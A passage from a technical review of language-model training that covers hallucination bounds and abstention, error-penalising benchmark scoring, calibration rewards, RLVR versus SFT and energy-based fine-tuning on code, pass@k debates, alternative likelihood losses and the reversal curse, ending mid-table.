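
### Recognising valid text and writing it

Kalai and colleagues made the argument more general by comparing writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a given text is valid. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can take this test. If E is the number of possible errors, it classifies a text as valid when it gives that text a probability above 1/E. Then

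error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid texts and δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it classifies as valid and the share of those texts in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of classification error. If the model accepts a false text, that text makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E. If the model rejects valid texts that make up, say, 20 percent of the distribution, this adds 10 percentage points to its classification error. A calibrated model also writes texts from the rejected group about 20 percent of the time. Each text in that group has a probability of at most 1/E, so the valid ones together account for at most V/E of the model's output, and the rest of what it writes from the group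 is false.

With prompts, V and E are the numbers of valid and wrong answers to each question. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier is wrong 15 percent of the time and δ is 0.02, at least 27 percent of the model's answers are errors (2 × 0.15 − 2/364 − 0.02).

The bound assumes error-free training text but doesn't assume that the facts are arbitrary, so it also covers other causes of error, such as a model unsuited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

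For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues extend the earlier result to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". If 20 percent of birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. They also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate only slightly above this minimum, so calibration alone doesn't force many more errors.

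### Whether abstaining escapes the bound

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound. If the training text contains "I don't know" for only 10 percent of the questions, the model's δ is 0.9, and subtracting 0.9 leaves no positive lower limit on the error rate. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and says "I don't know" when it finds nothing never hallucinates, but it predicts text very badly.

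Adding more abstentions to the pretraining text would not be enough. A model trained to predict that text learns to abstain about as often as abstentions appear in it. The model still has to spread the remaining probability over answers it can't tell apart.

"Calibrated" has a narrower meaning in this theory than in the GPT-4 plots. It means that the model's probabilities match how often statements occur in text, whereas the plots measure calibration on choices between four given answers. Kalai and Vempala say their theory would suggest the GPT-4 result, since post-training reduced both hallucinations and calibration, but they also note this difference. The plots are therefore weak evidence for the bound. A model that abstains when unsure could still report accurate confidence in the answers it gives, so the bound doesn't force developers to choose between accurate confidence and few errors.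 Kalai and colleagues cite an experimental study by Miao and Kearns as more direct support for the link between hallucination, calibration and facts seen once.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is inevitable for every model a computer can run. One of their proofs numbers all such models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to each question to be different from the one given by the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong at least once. Another proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. No program can answer this correctly in every case, so any model that always answers yes or no is wrong infinitely often.

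These proofs don't show how often a model would be wrong on questions people ask. The second proof also requires the model to answer every time. Mohsin and colleagues treat a refusal as a sign of incompleteness, while OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. The two sides mostly disagree about whether "I don't know" counts as a failure.

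Abstaining also makes a model less useful. A model that answers only from a fixed list avoids false statements but loses most of a language model's abilities. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to cover the full range of valid text. The loss of diversity in Olmo 3 is related, since removing errors explained part of it.

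### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

If post-training can teach models to abstain, the bound doesn't explain why hallucinations persist afterwards. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are graded. Most tests give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability p scores p on average, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Developers choose training data, methods and models by test scores, which favours models that guess.

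Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests, including MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to replies that don't help with the problem and 5 or 6 to fair replies with flaws such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score below an invented answer.

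They propose to keep 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, but to subtract t/(1 − t) for an error. Answering then scores, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 percent sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same answer would score 0.6 on average. A model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.2 by answering under either t = 0.75 or any rule that makes an error cost 3 points.

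Penalizing errors is an old idea, and some school and university entrance exams do it. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty. Otherwise, a model has to guess the penalty, and a developer who wants a high score has to tune the model for one particular test. When the penalty is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by answering exactly when its chance of being right is high enough. They also want to add this rule to existing tests, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if most other tests still reward guessing.

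### Testing scores that penalise errors

In the *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first compared two small OpenAI models without stating a grading rule.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
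| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy, but if each error subtracts 1 point, it scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. With instructions to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was right 21.8 percent of the time and o4-mini 20.2 percent. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from abstaining rather than from being less able to answer the questions.

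For this reason, researchers who study abstention often report both coverage, the share of questions that a model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. From the figures above, GPT-5-mini has a coverage of 37 percent and a risk of 57 percent, compared with 97 and 79 percent for o4-mini. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses both measures to discuss the argument about guessing, and does not count low coverage as a failure unless the risk is also reported.

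The second experiment tested whether the grading rule would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. A model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the average score per question without and with this check. The penalty for an error is either 0 or 1 point, and the question either states the penalty or doesn't.

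| Model | Cost 0, unstated | Cost 1, unstated | Cost 0, stated | Cost 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy (first column), the check reduced errors but lowered every model's score. With a stated rule, it raised every score. In the third column, the question told the models never to abstain, so they used the check to pick the better of their two answers instead. The results show that a developer can adapt the check to a stated rule, which is a weaker finding than one fixed method winning under every rule.

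Stating the penalty for errors also helped without the check. When the penalty was 1 point, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models were still far too confident. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Some developers already penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a "net score" that subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer. Under this score, guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50 percent confident, a threshold that suits some uses better than others. They acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so a model that abstains well under a stated rule may still misjudge how much an error matters in conversation. Their scheme also gives no credit for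 hedged answers such as "I would guess".

### Rewards that include calibration

Training can use similar scoring rules. One simple reward asks the model for an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and pays

y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, and it still rises with p, so the model should give its most likely answer and report its confidence honestly. A model that is 60 percent sure earns 0.36 on average by saying so and 0.20 by claiming certainty. With a reward for correctness alone, it would earn 0.6 whatever confidence it stated.

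This reward doesn't train a model to abstain. An answer with a 10 percent chance of being right still earns 0.01 on average if the model states that confidence, so a user may receive many false answers labeled with low confidence. A developer who wants fewer false answers has to reward abstaining as well.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) applies calibration to RLHF, where no checker decides whether an answer is right. The paper traces overconfidence partly to reward models that score answers higher when they state high confidence, whatever their quality. It tests two variants of PPO on models including Mistral-7B. PPO-M changes how developers train the reward model, and PPO-C changes how they compute the reward from its scores. Both keep the usual structure of RLHF, so they address the bias towards confident wording more directly than they address the sharpening that reward maximisation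 itself causes.

### Measuring post-trained models

Few developers publish calibration results for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. They regard the GPT-4 report as an exception whose example later releases didn't follow. In their position paper, they propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score and that reviewers treat a missing score as a flaw in the method. Testers already mark each answer right or wrong in most tests of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, so they would only need to record the model's confidence as well. Researchers have not yet agreed how to define correctness or confidence for essays and other open-ended text.

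The paper contains no new experiments, and its claim that post-training harms calibration relies heavily on GPT-4. Other researchers have found that overconfidence remained common in later models, but most of their measurements lack a base model for comparison. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave its answer a probability of 1.0 on 22.7 percent of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o Mini on 45.7 percent.

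Much of this overconfidence can be corrected without further training. After the researchers adjusted the raw probabilities with a statistical model, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 4.8 percent on every benchmark they tested. The average ECE across models was below 5 percent on most benchmarks and 7.4 percent on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. The raw probabilities therefore still helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, although they were too high. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version. It also compares the calibration of a base Llama model on MMLU with that of versions trained with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLVR. Such a comparison is needed to separate the effect of post-training from differences between model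 families.

Calibration errors are larger on harder questions. Kalai and colleagues report that most models on the leaderboard of Humanity's Last Exam had calibration errors above 70 percent, while all had accuracy below 30 percent. They also warn against using calibration error to measure hallucination, because a model that always states 0 percent confidence has no calibration error if its answers are all wrong and the largest possible error if they are all right.

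By direct counts, models make fewer false statements than before, but they still make many on difficult tests. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports average hallucination rates of 71.8 percent for GPT-5, 60 percent for Claude Opus and 53.8 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Larger models and models with web search hallucinated less. Longer reasoning helped less consistently, because it led to longer answers with more claims that could be wrong.

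## Code fine-tuning: task accuracy against likelihood

Rewarding correct answers can harm a model's calibration and make it worse at predicting text. Accuracy and prediction are both easy to measure for code, because unit tests check whether a program works and existing solutions can be used to test how well the model predicts. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of fine-tuning the same model. SFT continues next-token training on reference solutions, RLVR rewards programs that pass their tests, and a new method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), compares short passages generated by the model with the reference text.

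### One model, three training methods

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open base model, and 100,000 programming questions with Python solutions from the OpenCodeInstruct dataset. The team tested the resulting models on the Python problems in HumanEval and MBPP, and on MultiPL-E, which translates the HumanEval problems into other programming languages.

They report four measures. Greedy accuracy is the share of problems the model solves when it always picks the most likely next token. Pass@16 is the share of problems that at least one of 16 sampled programs solves. Validation cross-entropy is the next-token loss on held-out examples. The feature-matching loss measures how much the model's own continuations differ, on average, from the real ones. Lower is better for the last two.

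| Method | Greedy accuracy (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Cross-entropy (nats) | Feature-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 | 71.5 | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| SFT | 48.3 | 72.8 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| RLVR | 53.5 | 75.2 | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| EBFT | 54.8 | 77.1 | 0.207 | 0.258 |

RLVR raised greedy accuracy by 5 points but more than doubled the cross-entropy, raising perplexity from 1.40 to 2.17. SFT improved both measures of prediction and left greedy accuracy unchanged. EBFT did best on all four measures. These results are averages over the three tests, using each method's best results.

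Part of RLVR's damage comes from training without a KL penalty. When the team ran one pass of SFT and then one of RLVR, cross-entropy ended at 0.389 and greedy accuracy at 52.4 percent.

A model with a high cross-entropy can still write good code. A program that passes its tests earns the full reward even if it looks nothing like the reference solution. The RLVR model predicted the Python solutions worst, but it had the highest greedy accuracy on MultiPL-E, whose languages were absent from the training data. It scored 53.1 percent, compared with 52.4 for EBFT, 50.6 for the base model and 46.5 for SFT.

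The team repeated the comparison on translation with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using BLEU as the reward for RLVR. Cross-entropy rose from 1.87 to 2.45 with RLVR and fell to 1.78 with SFT and 1.67 with EBFT. EBFT also scored highest on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, with 0.725, against 0.717 for SFT and 0.697 for RLVR. But SFT raised the feature-matching loss from 0.637 to 0.690, so it does not always improve both measures of prediction.

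### How EBFT works

EBFT starts from ordinary training text. At regular intervals in a solution (every 8 tokens for code), the model generates four 8-token continuations. A frozen copy of the starting model then processes the real continuation and the four samples, each with the text before it. The activations from three of its layers form each continuation's feature vector φ.

With y for the real continuation, y₁ to yₙ for the samples and a dot for the similarity between two vectors, sample j receives the reward

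rⱼ = 2 φ(yⱼ)·φ(y) − (2 / (n − 1)) Σ φ(yⱼ)·φ(yₖ),

where the sum runs over the other samples. The first term rewards similarity to the real text, and the second penalises similarity among the samples. A reinforcement learning update then makes samples with high rewards more likely. On average, this reduces the squared distance between the mean feature vector of the model's continuations and that of the real ones. Developers can add the next-token loss with a weight γ, as in PPO-ptx.

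The penalty on similar samples keeps the model from collapsing to a single answer. In the Australian example, suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. The average reward for an answer is then 2q(y) − 2p(y), where q(y) is its share of the text and p(y) is the model's probability of giving it. Without the penalty, the rewards would be 1.0 for "Sydney", 0.6 for "Canberra" and 0.4 for the full sentence, so a model would maximize its average reward by always answering "Sydney". With the penalty, the reward for "Sydney" falls to −1.0 if the model always gives that answer, while the other two rewards stay at 0.6 and 0.4, so training moves probability back to those answers. All three rewards are zero when the model's probabilities match the shares in the text.

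EBFT therefore also learns the text's mistakes. It would answer "Sydney" half the time, whereas RLVR would learn to stop giving that answer. Its accuracy in the experiment depends on reference solutions that mostly work. But EBFT needs no tests, so developers can use it on code without them. After training on 40,000 samples of raw Python, the EBFT model reached 54.8 percent greedy accuracy and the SFT model 50.4 percent, with almost the same cross-entropy.

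### Why cross-entropy can fall below SFT's

SFT ended with a higher cross-entropy than EBFT, even though SFT minimises cross-entropy directly. If the features are rich enough to tell any two distributions apart, the feature-matching loss is strictly proper and has the same optimum as cross-entropy. Neither training run reaches that optimum, so either could end up closer to it.

Jelassi and colleagues attribute the result to whitening, which rescales the features so that a few strongly correlated ones don't dominate. The whitened loss approximates the χ² divergence, which sums the squared differences between true and model probabilities, each divided by the model's probability. Near the optimum, half the χ² divergence almost equals the KL divergence that cross-entropy training reduces. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the model's are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, half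 the χ² divergence is 0.022 and the KL divergence is 0.021.

This explains why feature matching lowers cross-entropy, but not why it lowers it further than SFT does. The model's practice at continuing from its own output doesn't obviously explain the difference either, because the test measures cross-entropy with the real text as context. Some of the gap comes from the added next-token term. The team's blog post, *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), describes EBFT as beating SFT on cross-entropy without optimising it, but reaching a loss of about 0.21 required the next-token term (γ = 0.1). Without that term (γ = 0), the loss was about 0.25, still below SFT's 0.289.

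Weakening the penalty on similar samples makes the objective improper, and cross-entropy rose during training when this was done without the next-token term. Removing the whitening hurt performance considerably. Giving the frozen network random weights hurt it only modestly, so the method can't depend entirely on features that capture meaning.

### Computation and scale

One pass of SFT took half an hour on a single H100 GPU. RLVR took about 28 hours on two of them, and EBFT about 36 hours with code that the team had not fully optimised. EBFT ran about 70 times as long as SFT for the same number of passes through the data. The experiment doesn't compare EBFT with SFT given that much computing time, which a developer could use to train a larger model or train on more data.

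The team also applied EBFT to larger models. Greedy accuracy on HumanEval rose from 37 to 60 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 55 to 69 percent for one with 7 billion. The team compared these results only with the base models, so it is unknown whether EBFT keeps its lead over SFT and RLVR at these sizes. Continuations of 8 tokens are also much shorter than the thousands of tokens a reasoning model writes before it answers, and checking the final result may matter much more for such long outputs.

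### Does RLVR add ability or concentrate probability?

RLVR raised pass@16 in this experiment, but other studies have found that the base model overtakes the tuned one when both get many more attempts. If a tester draws m answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the usual estimate of pass@k for that problem is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent.

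Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30 percent of its attempts and another in 3 percent, and training changes these rates to 95 and 0.1 percent. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 16.5 to 47.6 percent. With 100 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 98 to 55 percent, because the trained model rarely solves the second problem.

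*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. For mathematics, the researchers compared Llama and Qwen base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained with RLVR. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Results on code were similar, although the starting models there had already been fine-tuned.

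A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, so Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved on AIME 2024, a competition for American school students. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. In their own training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 steadily fell.

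They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. As further evidence, they report that the base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model solved. In a test on only two problems, the base model also gave the trained model's solutions a perplexity as low as that of the solutions the base model itself was most likely to write.

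By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by distillation (SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model) outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. RLVR can only reward solutions the model samples, but next-token training on a teacher's text can supply solutions the model would hardly ever sample.

Two simple remedies failed. Raising the temperature until the trained model's outputs were as random as the base model's recovered only part of the loss. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left accuracy at one attempt about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This drop is surprising because the penalty should keep a model closer to its starting distribution, and the theory of the optimum doesn't explain it.

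### Evidence for new abilities

Later work found both losses and gains. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared six pairs of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. After RLVR, the models could still solve 93 to 99 percent of the questions their base models could solve, but they gained fewer new questions than they lost. The paper also examined ProRL, a small model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning. On a task of counting animals' legs, ProRL succeeded 28 percent of the time in one attempt, compared with 4 percent for its base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model led by 40 percent to 30 percent. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts, the base model led by 93.3 percent to 83.3 percent, a difference of three problems out of 30.

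The result also depends on the test. According to *Beyond Pass@1* (2025), standard RLVR beat the starting model on AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024, but fell behind it on MATH-500, an easier set, when the number of attempts was large. The paper's own method, which also trains on new variations of the problems, stayed ahead on both.

The clearest gains come from tasks that the base model almost never solves. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained an image-reading model to navigate mazes. The base model never solved mazes with at least five steps and two turns in up to 512 attempts. After RLVR, the model solved about 10 percent of mazes with two turns. The base model might still have found a path after a million attempts, but a success rate that low would not be useful in practice.

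*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It tracked individual problems through training and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts while others stopped being solvable. Later in training, the losses increasingly cancelled the gains, so a falling pass@256 doesn't show that the model learned nothing new. Using only updates from problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. Updates from problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256, and the drop was larger at higher success rates.

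This suggests that developers should stop training on problems once the model solves them reliably. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if the training follows a curriculum. Another option is to learn only from wrong answers, which avoids reinforcing solutions that are already common. *AGPO* (2026), which largely accepts Yue and colleagues' account, warns that this approach improves single-attempt accuracy slowly and gives too little guidance when the model is still weak.

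The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a new ability. A base language model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle it can already produce any solution. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective only rescales those probabilities, but this can raise the success rate from one in a million attempts to one in ten. That is a new ability for someone who uses only the model's first answer. A lower solve rate at 1,000 attempts matters mainly to developers who can generate many answers and check them all, which is common for code and formal proofs. It also matters for further reinforcement learning, which needs correct samples to reward.

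### A fine-tuning loss that depends on the model

These results compare cross-entropy with rewards, but developers can also change the next-token loss itself. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies SFT with a family of losses,

loss = (1 − p^α) / α,

where p is the model's probability for the correct next token. As α approaches 0, this becomes the usual −log p. At α = 1, it is simply 1 − p.

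The losses differ in which tokens they emphasise. The gradient on the correct token's logit has magnitude p^α (1 − p), where α is 0 for the loss −log p and 1 for the loss 1 − p. With −log p, the magnitude is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01 and 0.5 for one with a probability of 0.5. With 1 − p, the magnitudes are about 0.01 and 0.25, so the model learns mostly from tokens to which it already assigns a substantial probability.

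Li and colleagues compared the two losses on mathematics, medical questions and puzzles that involve reading a word drawn with keyboard characters. Before training, the models gave the correct tokens an average probability of about 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 in medicine and 0.01 in the puzzles. The table gives the average score on each kind of test, in percent.

| Task and model | Before training | Trained with −log p | Trained with 1 − p |
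|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Word puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

In mathematics, the improvement came mainly from ignoring unlikely tokens. The smaller Qwen model scored 32.0 percent when trained with −log p on only the tokens with a probability of at least 0.2, almost as much as with 1 − p. Li and colleagues argue that for a strong model, unlikely tokens in long written solutions are mostly noise. In the puzzles, however, unlikely tokens are what the model has to learn. With 1 − p, it learns mostly from tokens it already favours, which Li and colleagues think reinforces its errors. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity in spelling between the Qwen model's answers and the correct words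 fell from 45 to 10 after training with 1 − p, but rose to 82 with −log p.

The better loss also depends on model size. In general instruction tuning with the same data, −log p did better on a 3-billion-parameter model, while 1 − p did better on a 14-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues suggest choosing a loss after measuring the average probability that the model gives to the new examples, but they caution that a model can be confidently wrong.

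Unlike −log p, the loss 1 − p is not a proper scoring rule. Its average falls linearly as probability moves to the most common answer, just as expected reward rises. In the Australian example, a model that always answers "Sydney" has a loss of 0.50, while one that matches the answer frequencies in the text has a loss of 0.62. The gain in mathematics may therefore come with less varied answers, but the accuracies in the table don't measure variety.

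### A pretraining loss designed for reinforcement learning

If RLVR works with what the model already samples, pretraining should prepare a good range of samples. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, tested whether a more spread-out model gives reinforcement learning more to work with. They first show that cross-entropy training is equivalent to reinforcement learning on single tokens, in which the correct token earns a reward of 1/p and every other token earns 0. They then change the reward for the correct token to

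(1/p) raised to the power (1 − p)^s,

where s is a setting that the paper calls β. At s = 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the reward is 2 at s = 0, 2.28 at s = −0.25 and 1.63 at s = 0.5. A negative s makes the model more confident, and a positive one keeps its probabilities more spread out. In separate runs, they penalised wrong tokens outside the model's 100 most likely ones, or gave a small reward to wrong tokens within the top 100.

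The models were pretrained on 500 billion tokens of general text and 100 billion tokens of text with more reasoning, then trained on mathematics using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Perplexity after pretraining was about the same under all the losses. But after RLVR, the loss setting that favours more confident predictions (s = −0.25) beat the one that favours more spread-out predictions in average accuracy, majority voting and pass@64, on the models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. Penalising very unlikely tokens also helped, and gave the best results on the 10-billion-parameter model.

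The more confident model also did better at pass@64. Spreading probability over more tokens adds useful alternatives, but it also adds bad continuations, and a long solution gives many chances to pick one. Raising the chance of an error at each token from 1 to 2 percent cuts the share of error-free 200-token solutions from 13 percent to less than 2. Reinforcement learning needs variety among complete correct solutions, and randomness in each token is a poor measure of that.

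Early in reinforcement learning, the spread-out models' entropy also collapsed and their answers became much shorter, while the models pretrained with changed rewards for wrong tokens remained more stable. But the advantage of confident pretraining seems to depend on model size. At 1 billion parameters, which the team tested only after pretraining, ordinary cross-entropy had a slightly higher average score than either value of s.

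## The reversal curse: facts learned in one direction only

A model can predict its training text very well and still give inconsistent answers. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as the mother of the actor Tom Cruise, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son when asked. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). A language model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn to complete "B is" with A.

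### Invented celebrities and real parents

To control which order a model had seen, Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts stated with the name first and 30 stated with the description first, each paraphrased 30 ways. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible.

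When a question followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 was right 50 percent of the time for name-first facts and 96.7 percent for description-first facts. When the question reversed the order, it was right 0.0 and 0.1 percent of the time. After a description, the right name was no more likely than a random name from the dataset in any of the 12 runs, which used models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Reverse accuracy was still 0 percent with a larger dataset of 40,000 documents that included 100 paraphrases of each fact.

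The team also tested real facts by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it identified them 79 percent of the time. They then asked it for the child of each parent in the 1,573 resulting child-parent pairs. GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33 percent of the pairs, although it had supplied every pair itself. This test is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training text. GPT-4's training may also have led it to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

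### Why a low loss permits it

By the chain rule, the next-token loss on the sentence "A is B" is

− log p(A) − log p(is | A) − log p(B | A is).

The reverse question depends on p(A | B is), which does not appear in this sum. Two models can have the same loss on this sentence even if one gives A a probability of 0.9 after "B is" and the other gives it 0.00001. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, but it only constrains a model's probabilities in contexts that occur in the training text.

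Training could still have improved the reverse answer indirectly, since the same weights produce both answers. To explain why it doesn't, Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's internal representation of A, because that helps predict B. Adding information about A to the representation of B would help only with later questions, which don't affect the update.

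An ideal predictor of human writing would do better, because people often state the same fact in both orders, so seeing one order should make the other more likely. The curse therefore differs from the collapse caused by reward maximisation, where the optimum itself is collapsed. The best predictor of everything people write would favour coherence, but a model can reach a low loss on a finite training text without it.

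The models could reverse a fact stated in the prompt, but had difficulty retrieving it from their weights. When the prompt contained an invented fact and three solved examples, GPT-3 models of every size gave the reverse answer 97 to 100 percent of the time. Some weaker models fail even with the fact in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested GPT-2 on sentences about fathers and sons and reports that the model strongly preferred the wrong name when the query reversed the order.

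### A path that is easy only backwards

A related failure occurs in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task from the first section, although in that task the prompt contains everything the model needs. A small graph shows how the shortcut works.

Suppose two paths leave node 7. One runs 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 and the other 7 → 5 → 2 → 8. The prompt lists the six edges in random order and gives 7 as the start and 8 as the goal, so the answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. Working backwards from 8 is simple because only one edge leads into each node along the way. You can reach 8 only from 2, 2 only from 5, and 5 only from 7.

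During training, the model predicts 2 after the correct beginning "7, 5", so it only has to find the edge that starts at 5. It can predict 8 in the same way from the edge that starts at 2, without using the goal. The goal matters only for the first step, where both 3 and 5 are possible. A model that has learned only this lookup will choose 3 half the time and then follow the edges to 9 and 4.

On new graphs, such a model has a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, on the first step and almost 0 on the other two. The average loss is 0.23 nats, a perplexity of 1.26. With paths of 20 steps, the average would fall to 0.035 nats, although half the answers would still be wrong.

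Bachmann and Nagarajan found this behaviour in their trained models. On new graphs with d paths, the models' accuracy was about 1/d, the same as guessing, even after they had fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The first step is hard to learn by itself because finding it takes a series of lookups, and one wrong lookup usually makes the result wrong. If each of five steps had ten candidate operations, there would be 100,000 combinations, and a learner would get no credit for a partly correct one.

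Training on the answer in reverse (8, 2, 5, 7) solved the task even for models trained from scratch, because every step is then a lookup. But a developer has to know in advance which order is easy. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that stories pose the same difficulty, because a writer may have to plan a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it.

### Training on reversed text

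Reversing the text can also help with facts. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. The loss is still next-token prediction, and the model learns the reversed text much like a second language.

Reversing the training text works better when names stay intact. Reversing the order of all the words teaches the model to write "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which doesn't help it produce the name in normal order. On a test with artificial names, word reversal gave 95.8 percent accuracy for two-word names but 2 percent for five-word names. Keeping each name intact gave 100 percent for both, and ordinary training gave 0 percent. Another version cuts the text at random into segments and reverses only the order of the segments.

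The team also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on invented celebrities. The table gives accuracy on reversed questions, in percent.

| Order in the training data | Ordinary training | Reversal with names intact | Reversal of random segments |
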